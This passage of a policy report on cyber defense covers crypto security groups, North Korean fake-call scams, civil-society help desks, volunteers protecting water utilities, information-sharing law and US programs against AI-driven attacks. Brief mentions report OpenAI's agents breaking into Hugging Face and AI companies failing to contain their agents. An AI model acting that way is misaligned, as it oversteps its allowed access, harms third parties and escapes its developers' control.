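SEAL also runs an information sharing center for the crypto industry, modeled on the one banks use. SEAL reports that the center has published over 300 threat reports and blocked more than 200,000 malicious web domains. Its partners include MetaMask and Phantom, two popular wallets (apps for storing and sending cryptocurrency). According to SQ Magazine, anyone who finds a phishing site can use a SEAL tool to submit a report with cryptographic proof. The network checks the proof automatically and sends the report to every partner wallet, which can warn its users immediately. SEAL therefore doesn't have to decide whether to trust the sender.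 The automatic check removes much of the verification delay and makes it harder for an attacker to get a legitimate site blocked.

### Moving the money before the thief does

Many crypto projects keep their users' money in programs that anyone can send instructions to. Suppose a thief finds a flaw in a program that holds $10 million and withdraws $2 million. A rescuer could use the same flaw to move the other $8 million to safety. But the rescuer has no more permission than the thief, and the public record of transfers would show two strangers exploiting the same flaw. Consulting a lawyer first would probably take too long to save the money.

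SEAL's answer is the Whitehat Safe Harbor Agreement, which offers legal protection to white hats, the hackers who look for flaws to protect people. *SEAL 911*, by Dedaub, a security firm that belongs to SEAL, describes the agreement as a way to remove barriers to immediate action. SEAL reports that Uniswap, a large crypto exchange, now offers this kind of protection. A project has to promise the protection in advance because its owners may be asleep when a theft begins.

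A project can promise not to sue, but it can't bind a prosecutor or the police in another country. A thief who gets caught could also claim to have been rescuing the money. Projects can make that excuse much less believable by announcing beforehand where rescuers must send whatever they save.

### North Korean operators and borrowed faces

North Korean hackers cost the crypto industry more than any other attackers. SEAL's *2Q 2026 Threat Intel Summary* (2026) lists 47 well-established incidents between April and June, which caused losses of about $115.4 million plus some bitcoin and ether. SEAL's *DPRK* attributes 77 percent of the $115.4 million, or roughly $89 million, to North Korea. Most attempts SEAL tracked did not lead to a theft, but the successful ones are becoming more costly.

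SEAL found that a North Korean group called TraderTraitor went unnoticed for six weeks inside the crypto companies LayerZero and Bitget and for eight weeks inside Binance. An emergency line is little use during those weeks because nobody at the company knows to call. The sharing center has a better chance of helping, and SEAL has published the web domains of fake companies that the group used in 2026.

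Another North Korean group, which Mandiant calls UNC1069, tricks people with fake video calls. CryptoPotato's *SEAL Warns of Daily Fake Zoom Attacks* describes how the attackers message the victim from the stolen Telegram account of someone the victim knows, often one with earlier conversations that make the message look normal. They invite the victim to a Zoom or Teams meeting and ask them to install an "update," which is malware. The malware can give the attackers the victim's cryptocurrency and Telegram account, which they can then use to approach the victim's friends. SEAL was tracking several attempts a day and has published 164 indicators to help people recognize them.

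Some of the faces on these calls are deepfakes, according to Mandiant research summarized in TechRadar's *North Korean hackers use AI-generated video to deliver malware*. Rankiteo's *UNC1069* describes research by the company Validin showing that the attackers also keep footage from their fake calls and reuse it in later ones, so a victim who sees a friend's face may be watching an old recording, which requires no AI.

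There is decent evidence that this group has used deepfakes, but much less on how often it uses them or whether they fool more people than recordings do. Recorded Future concluded in *H1 2026 Malware and Vulnerability Trends* (2026) that attackers in the first half of the year mostly used AI to improve their existing methods. The fake calls fit that description, since they rely mostly on the stolen account and the false update.

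The evidence is even weaker for North Korea's IT workers, who get remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities. The security company CrowdStrike identified 33 of these operations in March 2025 and 45 in March 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Those totals cover the whole scheme, so they don't show how many workers used AI to create a face or a résumé. The workers also have human help. At least nine Americans have gone to prison since 2025 for helping them, and SEAL has found that some of the workers now recruit other people.

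### Journalists and activists

Activists and journalists sometimes can't report an attack to the authorities because the authorities may be behind it. Access Now, a digital rights organization, runs a 24-hour Digital Security Helpline for human rights defenders worldwide.

No single help desk has every skill or language its callers need. CiviCERT, a response team that dates from 2014, coordinates many help desks. Trusted Introducer's *Civil Society Computer Incident Response Center* describes it as a partnership of internet companies, nongovernmental organizations and individuals who contribute some of their time.

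HRonlinePH's *Incident response and Proactive services* (2017) reproduces CiviCERT's outline of how it handles a case. Responders first set up a secure channel with the person reporting the incident. They investigate whether an attack happened and how far it went, then help collect any further evidence. Finally, they identify the partner with the right skills to deal with it. For example, someone who advises activists on passwords might pass a journalist's phone to a specialist who can search it for spyware.

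Each handover exposes the victim to another stranger. A bank that shares an indicator reveals little about its customers, but a journalist's phone may contain the names of confidential sources. The members therefore need a way to judge one another. Some of this checking happens outside the network. Trusted Introducer, a European service that keeps a directory of response teams, has accredited CiviCERT, according to TF-CSIRT's *CiviCERT (DE)*. Other teams can therefore know that CiviCERT is genuine, but not that every volunteer in every partner organization is trustworthy. A member can limit the damage from a bad partner by asking for the victim's consent and passing on only what the next person needs.

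One victim's case can also help others. Access Now's *Press Releases* announced in April 2026 that the helpline had published a forensic analysis of a hack-for-hire campaign (hacking done for paying clients) against Egyptian journalists. Because the campaign crossed borders, a helpline that takes calls from many countries was more likely than any one newsroom to connect the attacks. Other journalists can use such a report to check whether they received the same phishing messages.

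Help desks have started to see cases involving AI. Digital Rights Foundation's *Digital Security Helpline 2025* lists AI-generated manipulation and impersonation among the harms it dealt with in Pakistan, alongside coordinated harassment and the sharing of intimate images. This is good evidence that victims encounter AI-generated material, but hack-for-hire phishing and spyware already worked before language models existed.

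### Small water utilities

About 91 percent of the roughly 50,000 community water systems in the United States serve fewer than 10,000 people each, and most of these have no security staff. Michigan Public (2025) quotes Hughes, a plant operator with no background in security, who found it "scary that I'm the only door" between Iranian hackers and the local water supply.

Hughes takes part in DEF CON Franklin, a project of the DEF CON hacker conference and the University of Chicago. Its founders named it after Benjamin Franklin, who started a volunteer fire department in Philadelphia. So many people volunteered when it began in 2024 that the organizers closed sign-ups after 350. In the first nine months, volunteers worked with five utilities in four states, according to Lyons of The Register.

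The repairs were mostly basic. The Record's *DEF CON volunteers step up to help water sector* mentions default passwords, multifactor authentication (a second check besides the password), maps of the control equipment and searches for weaknesses. A reporter told Scientific American that utilities often don't know which devices are on their network. One volunteer also dealt with a Chinese phishing attack on an employee of a Utah utility.

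Finding utilities that wanted help was harder than finding volunteers. Jake Braun, one of the founders, had imagined that all 50,000 utilities would ask for help, but many asked why China or Iran would care about them. Utilities also tend to distrust outsiders. The National Rural Water Association (NRWA), which already trained and supported many of them, introduced the volunteers and suggested starting with a small pilot.

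By August 2026, Franklin had nearly 450 volunteers and had sent many of them to utilities in seven states. That is still only one volunteer for every hundred small water systems. *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (McLaughlin, 2026) reports that attackers broke into more than 30 Minnesota water systems in late July. SiliconANGLE's *DEF CON hackers launch Water Watch Center to defend small water utilities* (2026) adds that about twelve states then reported similar activity, and that officials suspected Iran but hadn't confirmed it. The American Water Works Association (AWWA) described attacks on internet-connected control equipment. Small utilities often leave such equipment exposed with weak passwords, so attackers can do real damage with simple techniques. None of these accounts suggests that the attackers needed AI.

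On August 7 Franklin and NRWA launched the Water Watch Center, which pays five security companies to provide free monitoring to small utilities. When a company's software detects a problem, the company alerts the utility and sends a report, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The utility can then fix the problem itself or ask for a Franklin volunteer. Volunteers also connect utilities to the monitoring service, and Braun said making these connections had turned out to be one of the most expensive parts of the process.

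Volunteers matter because many small utilities can't act on a warning without help. Braun described one with two employees, one of whom also ran the town's Fourth of July parade. After a separate pilot, the Cyber Readiness Institute's *Water Utilities Need Cyber Support* similarly advised future programs to recognize that "free" isn't enough and to include hands-on technical help. Software that monitors office computers may also miss an attacker who sends commands directly to the equipment that runs a pump.

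By late November, more than 100 water systems in 26 states had contacted the center, according to *Water utilities in 26 states have signed up for cyber help* (Teale, 2026). *Nearly 100 small water utilities seek free cybersecurity monitoring* (Industrial Cyber Brief, 2026) gives a slightly lower number and reports that monitoring of the first systems had begun. One hundred is only about 0.2 percent of the small systems.

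These numbers measure activity. To learn how many attacks the help prevents, someone would have to compare utilities that received it with similar ones that didn't, and the program is still too small for that. Suppose attackers break into 2 percent of small utilities each year and the help cuts this to 1 percent. Among 100 utilities, that would mean one break-in a year instead of two, a difference that could easily be chance. A reliable comparison would need about 2,300 utilities in each group. If the center grows to serve the tens of thousands of utilities that Braun hopes for, it could connect them in random order and compare those already connected with those still waiting.

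### How to tell a rescuer from an attacker

People who turn to a help desk have to trust a stranger when they are most frightened, so attackers pose as helpers. Two such schemes have caught people who thought they were being careful. SEAL has warned that people pretending to be white hats were contacting projects on the Solana blockchain with what looked like demonstrations of security flaws. Running the demonstration downloaded and started the attackers' code. In the other scheme, which is growing, attackers combine a stolen Gmail account with a call from fake support staff.

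People can no longer rely on a familiar voice or face to decide whether a caller is genuine, so it is safer to judge callers by what they ask for. SEAL 911 promises never to ask for payment, private keys or a seed phrase, the list of words that unlocks a wallet. Anyone who asks for these in its name is an impostor, however convincing they look. Researchers also treat a request to type commands into a computer during a video call as a warning sign. These rules only protect people who know them, and someone who has just lost their savings may not stop to look them up.

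Confirming a meeting through a second channel also helps. If the invitation came on Telegram, a reply on Telegram may go to the thief, so it's better to call a number from an old email or business card. A project that receives a demonstration from an unknown researcher can run it on an isolated computer, as Demir did.

Help desks also have to check their callers, because someone could pose as a journalist and ask for help to "recover" the real journalist's account. The responder can ask one of the journalist's colleagues to confirm the request, but this takes time and may tell the colleague that the journalist is in trouble. A caller in hiding may have nobody who can safely vouch for them.

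Franklin screens its volunteers by experience, and everyone it has sent out has had at least ten years. Many are former government employees with security clearances or work on the security teams of very large companies. The screening makes an impostor less likely, because a long career is harder to fake than a face, but it also excludes students like Demir. Even an honest, experienced volunteer could interrupt the water supply by mistake, so it would help if the utility and the volunteer agreed before the work starts on who would pay.

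### Long hours and a handful of donors

Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes 168 hours a week, which is a little over four full-time jobs, or 56 volunteers who each give three hours. SEAL therefore pays some of its people. According to its financial report for 2025, it has five full-time and five part-time positions, plus two contractors, and staff often work overtime. Franklin goes further and pays companies to watch the networks day and night, which leaves volunteers with work they can schedule.

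SEAL needs a steady income to pay its staff, and its money comes from very few sources. In the first eleven months of 2025 it received about $1.94 million, with 97 percent coming from institutional donors and $3,481 from individual community members. It was spending about $157,000 a month and had enough for roughly six months, including money that donors still owed it. It had raised about half of what it needed for 2026.

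SEAL has asked donors to give every year, and in the spring of 2026 it joined a round of quadratic funding, which uses a shared pool of money to reward projects with many small donors. In the standard version, organizers add up the square roots of a project's donations, square the total and subtract the donations themselves. A hundred people who give $1 each would earn the project a match of 100² − 100 = $9,900, while one person who gives $100 would earn it no match. (The organizers scale all the matches down if the pool is too small.) Quadratic funding makes a project less dependent on any single supporter, although someone still has to fund the pool. It also rewards anyone who splits a donation among false names, so it needs the same protection against fake identities as Community Notes does.

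Help desks for activists face the same shortage. ProtectDefenders.eu, an EU-backed program that offers emergency grants, relocation and digital protection, helped more than 10,460 people in its latest reporting period. But EEAS's *ProtectDefenders.eu Annual Report 2024–2025* states that the program could meet only a fraction of the legitimate requests.

Franklin's first money for the Water Watch Center came from Craig Newmark, the founder of Craigslist. In August, Braun was waiting to hear about two other large grants. He said the project could sustain its current work but would need far more money to reach tens of thousands of utilities, and that the federal government would eventually have to pay.

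## What central authorities add, and what resilience requires

Governments can give defenders steady funding, and they have powers that donor-funded groups lack. They can protect companies from lawsuits over information they share, require others to report attacks, arrest suspects, and seize servers. They can also help people whom no defense group would admit.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines societal resilience as the ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. For example, a water utility can resist an attack by replacing its default passwords, absorb one by running its pumps by hand, recover by restoring its computers from backups, and adapt by fixing the weakness. Bengio and colleagues judge that current efforts to build resilience are uneven and largely untested.

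Most of the groups in the earlier cases concentrated on resisting attacks. Nick Andersen, the acting head of CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, thinks the alarm about flaws found by AI may have drawn attention away from other parts of resilience. He was speaking after a series of outages, including one that halted flights and that he said had no link to a cyberattack (Starks, 2026, *Cyberattack or no, parade of tech outages highlight need for resilient systems*). A utility that can run its pumps by hand is prepared for both cyberattacks and outages with other causes.

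### Legal protection for sharing

A company that warns others about a break-in may fear that the warning will be used as evidence against it. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces that fear. *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), a guide for companies by the law firm K&L Gates, explains that the act limits lawsuits over shared threat information, exempts the information from public-records requests, and protects companies against antitrust claims for cooperating. Sharing is voluntary, and the protections apply only if the company meets certain conditions.

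The act lapsed on September 30, 2025. Congress has since revived it through short extensions, with further brief gaps between them. The latest extension runs to December 11, 2026, according to DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026). Banks, utilities and other industries want protection until 2035, according to DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026). But Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insists that a long renewal include a provision on speech, and this has stalled the renewal in the Senate, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

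Waiting for a lawyer caused most of the delay in the hospital example. Lawyers can approve sharing in advance if they know what the law will be, but an act that keeps expiring gives them a reason to review the arrangement every few months.

People who find security flaws have weaker legal protection than companies that share information about them. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has directed federal prosecutors not to charge researchers who act in good faith. K&L Gates points out that any administration can change this policy and that it doesn't stop private lawsuits or state prosecutions.

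### Compulsory reports and arrests

A voluntary exchange receives few reports that embarrass the sender. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act makes one kind of report mandatory. From September 11, 2026, manufacturers must report any flaw in their products that attackers are exploiting. They must send a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours, both to a national response team and to ENISA. Filing a report doesn't by itself increase the manufacturer's liability.

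The duty covers only exploited flaws, so it leaves out most of the thousands that AI tools have found. It also doesn't apply to volunteers who write software without selling it, and it wouldn't clearly have required OpenAI to tell anyone that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring that, since developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents under it.

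In 2022 the US Congress passed a law that would require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious incidents within 72 hours. It left the details to a rule from CISA, which missed its October 2025 deadline and postponed the rule to 2026.

Arrests remain rare. On December 5, the FBI warned of automated attacks on government and private organizations but announced no arrests or charges and identified no suspects (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). Many of the attackers are probably beyond the FBI's reach. Microsoft has linked Artex, one of the ready-made attack frameworks, to a group in Cambodia and to state-backed hackers in China. Even the arrests over Conficker's fake antivirus software took about two years and involved police from several countries.

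### Money and people

The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC) serves American state and local governments, many of which have no security staff. Its federal funding ended on September 30, 2025, the day the sharing law lapsed, and it began charging its members. A town that can't pay is now in the same position as a small company outside Athena or Lightwell. The fee may be less than a small town would lose in one break-in, but the towns that most need help are the least likely to know that.

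CISA, which would have to fill such gaps, lost about a third of its staff in 2025. Starks's *Could Nick Andersen's leadership outlast the clock on his acting role?* (2026) reported in November that Andersen was approaching the legal limit on his time as acting director and that the White House had nominated nobody as permanent director. DiMolfetta's *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years* (2026) reported that the official in charge of the agency's response to software flaws was also leaving.

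### What Washington did in 2026

On July 14 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearing house for software flaws that the Treasury, CISA and the Defense Department run with private companies. It followed an executive order that President Trump signed in June. Officials promised to patch flaws at unprecedented speed and said Gold Eagle had already begun to receive reports, though they didn't say how many (White House, 2026).

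Gold Eagle uses AI to combine vulnerability reports and rank them by urgency, then passes selected ones to VINCE, an existing platform where finders and software makers arrange fixes. The coordination center that Carnegie Mellon set up after the Morris worm runs VINCE, so the new program depends partly on one of the oldest institutions in the field. In August, CISA and the Treasury launched a reporting tool that detects duplicates (Jamison, 2026, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*).

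Companies don't have to report flaws to Gold Eagle or fix the ones it identifies. At the launch, the administration hadn't named an agency to run the program day to day or explained how it would protect the data (SC Media, *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination*, 2026). Companies also can't assume that the 2015 act covers a report that passes through a university's platform. Experts interviewed in Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) called the government's promises overblown but thought the program could help organizations decide which of the many reported flaws to patch first.

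At the end of November, CISA issued an alert about attacks run by AI agents, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026). It reports "numerous" incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments and infrastructure operators. According to the alert, the frameworks use familiar techniques against familiar weaknesses, but reach more targets and try more ways in. The alert urges organizations to patch quickly, take equipment off the public internet and divide their networks, but does not require them to. CISA can issue binding orders to federal civilian agencies, and the alert refers other organizations to one of these orders as a guide to which patches matter most.

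The FBI's Countershift campaign began on November 30 and runs to March 1. Caputo (2026) reports in *New FBI program targets AI cyberattacks* that all 55 FBI field offices are taking part and that help is available to anyone from a large corporation to a family business. The campaign covers stolen access keys, tampered software updates, impostors who apply for jobs, and ways to keep working during an attack. Participation is voluntary. In return for its help, the FBI mainly wants early reports so that it can warn others. Its cyber chief, Brett Leatherman, has complained that companies misunderstand what the bureau does with their information and share too little.

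The FBI's December 5 notice, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), shows that some of that information may be of little use by the time others receive it. ("Super Intelligence" is the term that an executive order prescribes for AI.) The notice lists internet addresses that attackers had used, but advises organizations to check each one before blocking it, because a cloud company may since have reassigned it to someone harmless. It also lists the word "artex" in the text that a program uses to identify itself to websites, which an attacker can easily change. Other signs it describes would be harder to disguise, such as bursts of requests and quick changes after a failure.

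In December, Nick Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology, a nonprofit, testified before two House subcommittees about three recent cyber incidents and one outage. In *Upheaval, Action, Leadership*, Leiserson (2026) called on Congress "to shore up our institutions and to marshal our fellow Americans." He was right to address this general appeal to Congress. Agencies can offer advice and set up voluntary programs on their own, but only Congress can renew the sharing law or provide multiyear funding.

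### Who should pay

On August 27, the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and dozens of other organizations published an open letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. It has more than 100 signatories, according to CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"*. The letter predicts that AI-enabled attacks will become far more widespread within months, and argues that defenders can use the same advances to fix old weaknesses first.

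The letter asks every organization to treat its worst weaknesses as an emergency, and security companies to share tested methods and help install defenses. It says governments should coordinate the response and pay for essential services that lack staff or money, and AI developers should provide access to their models, training, hands-on support and "significant funding." It doesn't specify an amount or a deadline for any of these requests.

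John Strand, who owns the security company Black Hills Information Security, wanted OpenAI and the other signatories to go much further. He asked why companies that earn billions from security don't give threat information away and protect towns for free, though he acknowledged that some already do. Donald McFarlane, an adviser to the security company Xcape, saw a pattern in which "industry identifies an emergency; government buys industry's solution." He wanted the signatories to risk their own money, and public funds to go first to basics such as making backups and taking industrial controllers off the internet. The attacks on Minnesota's water systems support his priorities.

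Jake Williams of IANS Research objected that AI companies had failed to contain their own agents and now had an interest in presenting AI-driven break-ins as inevitable. The early alarms make this a fair criticism of OpenAI's role in the Hugging Face case.

Developers can point to what they have already contributed, but most of Anthropic's commitment to Project Glasswing was credit for using its own model, and maintainers like Stenberg need people more than reports. A good economic argument for charging developers is that a company that doesn't pay for the damage its product makes possible has too little reason to prevent it. But a charge would be hard to apply fairly, because attackers can also run models that anyone can download, and the developers of those models may be in countries that wouldn't collect it.

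### One coordinator, many centers or better tools

*Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for a strong government coordinator. It recommends that the executive branch rank flaws and share guidance, and that Congress require, or at least strongly encourage, thorough checks of government and private networks. Congress would also fund repairs for open-source projects, small businesses and local utilities. The best argument for this position comes from weakest-link tasks, where a government can require or pay for protection that some members would never buy themselves. The paper also calls for a coalition of companies and more independent institutions, rather than leaving everything to the government.

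Followers of Elinor Ostrom would prefer many overlapping centers, each close to the people it serves. Such centers can try different methods, and members can turn to another if one is slow or wrong. In September, customers of the software company Citrix learned of attacks on its NetScaler products from unofficial warnings over a weekend, before the company issued its own, according to Kapko (2026), in *Citrix patches actively exploited NetScaler zero-days after a weekend of unofficial warnings*. Customers would have waited longer if warnings could have come only from the manufacturer or the government. New centers can also form around a new problem. IAPS's *Detecting Offensive Cyber Agents* proposes an exchange through which AI developers and cloud companies would detect attacking agents where those agents run, and would cooperate to stop them.

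Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, puts less faith in institutions of any size. He worries that a body strong enough to protect everyone could turn the same powers on them, or fall into the hands of someone who would. The Egyptian journalists who turned to Access Now had reason to share that worry. In his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, Buterin proposed speeding up technologies that make defense easier than attack, which he calls d/acc, for "defensive acceleration." His examples include encryption, more secure software and hardware, and Community Notes. A secure phone protects its owner whoever is in government, without the owner having to ask for help.

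The three positions are partly compatible. For example, a government could pay for secure software that many independent centers distribute. But the positions conflict over whether anyone should be able to give orders and who should hold the information that defenders collect.

### A fast attack

Leatherman said that attackers using Artex had gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in less than three hours. Otto (2026) notes in *FBI’s Countershift cyber campaign focuses on thwarting attackers’ use of AI tools* that the FBI didn't say how common this was, but Canadian officials have reported the same timing.

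Suppose an attacker wants to break into 100 organizations, each break-in takes three hours, and a warning takes 28 hours to reach everyone, as in the hospital example. If the attacker targets one organization at a time, the warning arrives during the tenth break-in, and 90 organizations can still prepare. If the attacker targets ten at a time, the warning arrives after 90 break-ins, while the last ten are under way.

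Once such an attack has begun, neither a national coordinator nor a network of smaller centers can help much unless computers both send the warning and act on it. Defenses already in place work much better, which favors Buterin's approach. CISA's advice to choose in advance who may shut a system down, and to test how they will do it, is also a way to prepare before an attack. Following it costs little and makes the defender less dependent on reaching a lawyer or manager at night.

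But someone has to install the defenses, and many Windows users failed to do so in time for Conficker. CSIS acknowledges that the best results for AI-based defense come from pilots and controlled tests. A coordinator could do the most good before an attack, by paying for protection at places that would otherwise have none.

A coordinator is also useful after an attack, when too many victims need help at once. Greig (2026), in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*, cites response companies that had seen 30 to 100 percent more breaches over the past month than a year earlier. If these companies can handle 20 percent more cases than last year, a 30 percent rise leaves about 8 percent of victims without help, and a doubling leaves 40 percent. The companies will probably serve their existing customers first, but a government could send its own responders to a hospital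 that isn't a customer.

### A slow campaign

An attacker who works slowly gives defenders time to compare notes, but someone has to see enough of the campaign to recognize it. Suppose an attacker breaks into three organizations in each of ten industries over a year. Each industry's sharing center receives at most three reports, which could easily look like coincidence, while a coordinator that received all thirty might see the pattern. Bouwman and colleagues found that two leading security companies' feeds barely overlapped, which suggests that this problem is real. Compulsory reporting would help most here, because victims of a quiet break-in have little reason to publicize it.

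Even so, a central body may not be the first to publish a warning. In its November 13 advisory on Artex, the FBI said several groups had used the tool since at least August. Google had published its own advice two weeks earlier. The FBI may have warned some victims privately before its advisory, and an investigation can be a good reason to stay silent. But other defenders were better off because Google didn't have to wait for the FBI.

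A coordinator can also miss what nobody reports to it. Activists whose own government may be attacking them won't send it their evidence, which is partly why the proposed AI Influence Observatory relies on independent members. No institution detected the XZ backdoor before one engineer happened to notice it. Better tools would let more people make such discoveries, provided those people don't all rely on the same tool.

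### When the center fails

A center that collects secret flaws and reports of break-ins is an attractive target. Greig lists recent breaches at the FBI, the CIA and the departments of Defense, Treasury and Justice, among others. Two of those departments help run Gold Eagle. None of the breaches is known to have exposed Gold Eagle's data, but they weaken the argument that sensitive information is safest with the government.

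Centers can also fail without an attack. In November, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was leaving after clashes with other officials over AI security, according to *National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross leaving the government* (Geller, 2026). He had helped launch Gold Eagle four months earlier. The sharing law also lapsed for every American company at once.

Overlapping centers do much better on this test if they are independent. A single center that is down 5 percent of the time leaves its members without help for about 18 days a year. If three independent centers could each do the job, all three would be down together for only about an hour a year. That figure doesn't hold if the centers depend on the same grant, law or platform. CISA's disclosure program already used VINCE when Gold Eagle began sending flaws there, so an outage at VINCE would interrupt both. As a partial remedy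 for political disruption, CSIS proposes that CISA design a national system for tracking breaches, then hand the routine work to a new federally funded research center, whose staff would be less likely to leave with each change of leadership.

Tools that people already have would keep working for at least a while if every center closed. A wallet could still warn its owner about the fake websites on its list, but someone would have to add new ones. Software also needs repairs, which often depend on one maintainer with no deputy.
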